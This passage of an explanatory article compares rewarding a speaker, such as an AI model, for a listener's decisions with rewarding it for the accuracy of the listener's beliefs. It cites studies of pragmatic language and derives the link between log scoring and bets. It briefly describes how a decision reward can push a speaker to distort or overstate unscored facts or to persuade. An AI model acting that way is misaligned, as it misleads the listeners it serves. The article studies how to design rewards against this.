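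The mistake did less harm with the messages from the 99 human guides. In later patches, a literal listener averaged 0.79 points. Listeners that always assumed a horizon of 1 or 4 averaged 0.83 and 0.91 respectively, though each assumption was right for only about a third of the tourists. A listener that knew the true horizon averaged 0.93, and one that inferred it averaged 0.94. The researchers think inferring the horizon had this tiny advantage because participants didn't follow the theory exactly, even when the experiment fixed the horizon.

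People use both kinds of message in natural language. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) collected 2,568 messages from people telling an assistant which flight to book. Some messages applied only to the current options ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others described general preferences ("anything but american"). The researchers' model assumes that speakers try both to get the right flight now and to describe what they like. A weight called nearsightedness sets the balance between the two goals. The model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the messages only as descriptions of actions.

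### The case for each target

The main argument for rewarding decisions is that they are what the designer ultimately cares about. The 2021 paper calls beliefs an unsatisfying objective because they are unobservable and have no consequences on their own. A decision reward also tolerates harmless inaccuracy and doesn't require designers to estimate the listener's beliefs. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts* (2024), which applies the signalling bandit task to language models, notes that people often round the time to a multiple of five minutes but give the exact time to somebody setting a watch. A strict reward for accuracy would penalize the rounding even when the listener only wants to know whether it is lunchtime.

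The argument for rewarding beliefs is that designers seldom know every decision a message will affect. A decision reward covers only the choices the designer thought of, and the speaker may distort anything else if doing so helps with those choices. It also requires the designer to know which choices are good for the listener. If the designer uses its own preferences instead, the reward becomes one for persuasion, like a reward for votes or sales. A message can also make the listener's belief more accurate without changing the decision, in which case the speaker gets no reward, as in the A/B game with unequal odds.

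### Scoring beliefs by the choices they will serve

Rewarding the speaker for the listener's beliefs is closely related to rewarding it for the listener's decisions. Suppose the listener in the left/right example can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the state is left. It buys whenever the price $c$ is below its belief in left. When the speaker says "left" and raises that belief from 50% to 90%, the listener starts buying tickets priced between 0.5 and 0.9.

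If all prices from 0 to 1 are equally likely, these tickets come up 40% of the time. When the state is left, they earn 0.3 each on average, so the message gains the listener 0.12. When the state is right, they lose 0.7 each on average, so the message loses the listener 0.28. These amounts are half the changes in the listener's squared error, which falls from 0.25 to 0.01 when the state is left and rises from 0.25 to 0.81 when it is right. Rewarding the speaker for the listener's decisions, averaged over all prices, is therefore equivalent to rewarding the speaker for reducing the squared error of the listener's beliefs.

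Now give each price the weight $1/(c(1-c))$, so that very cheap and very expensive tickets count most. When the state is left, the message is worth

$$\int_{0.5}^{0.9}\frac{1-c}{c(1-c)}\,dc=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}=0.59\text{ nats}=0.85\text{ bits}.$$

This sum equals the listener-accuracy reward for naming the true side, and for a false "left" it is −2.32 bits. So the log score is a decision reward for a listener that may face a bet at any odds. If the only price is 0.5, the speaker gains nothing by moving the listener from 60% to 90%. The same is true when designers reward only correct picks.

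Designers can also choose weights between rewarding only beliefs and rewarding only decisions. If a doctor would treat a dangerous infection at a probability of 5%, the reward should depend mostly on whether a message moves the doctor's estimate across that threshold. If the threshold varies from patient to patient, the reward should cover the whole range of thresholds, and the speaker then does best to report its true confidence, as in linguistic calibration. When there are many questions, designers can give more weight to those that matter more to the listener's decision. A house seller's reward would then depend more on whether the buyer learns that the cellar floods than on whether the buyer knows the colour of the shed.

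The calculation assumes that the listener makes the best choice given its beliefs. If the listener sometimes picks the option that looks worse to it, as in the simulations, the speaker still has a reason to overstate. Designers who can't rule this out can add a smaller reward for accuracy on every question, or a flat penalty for false statements like the penalty that fitted people's choices.
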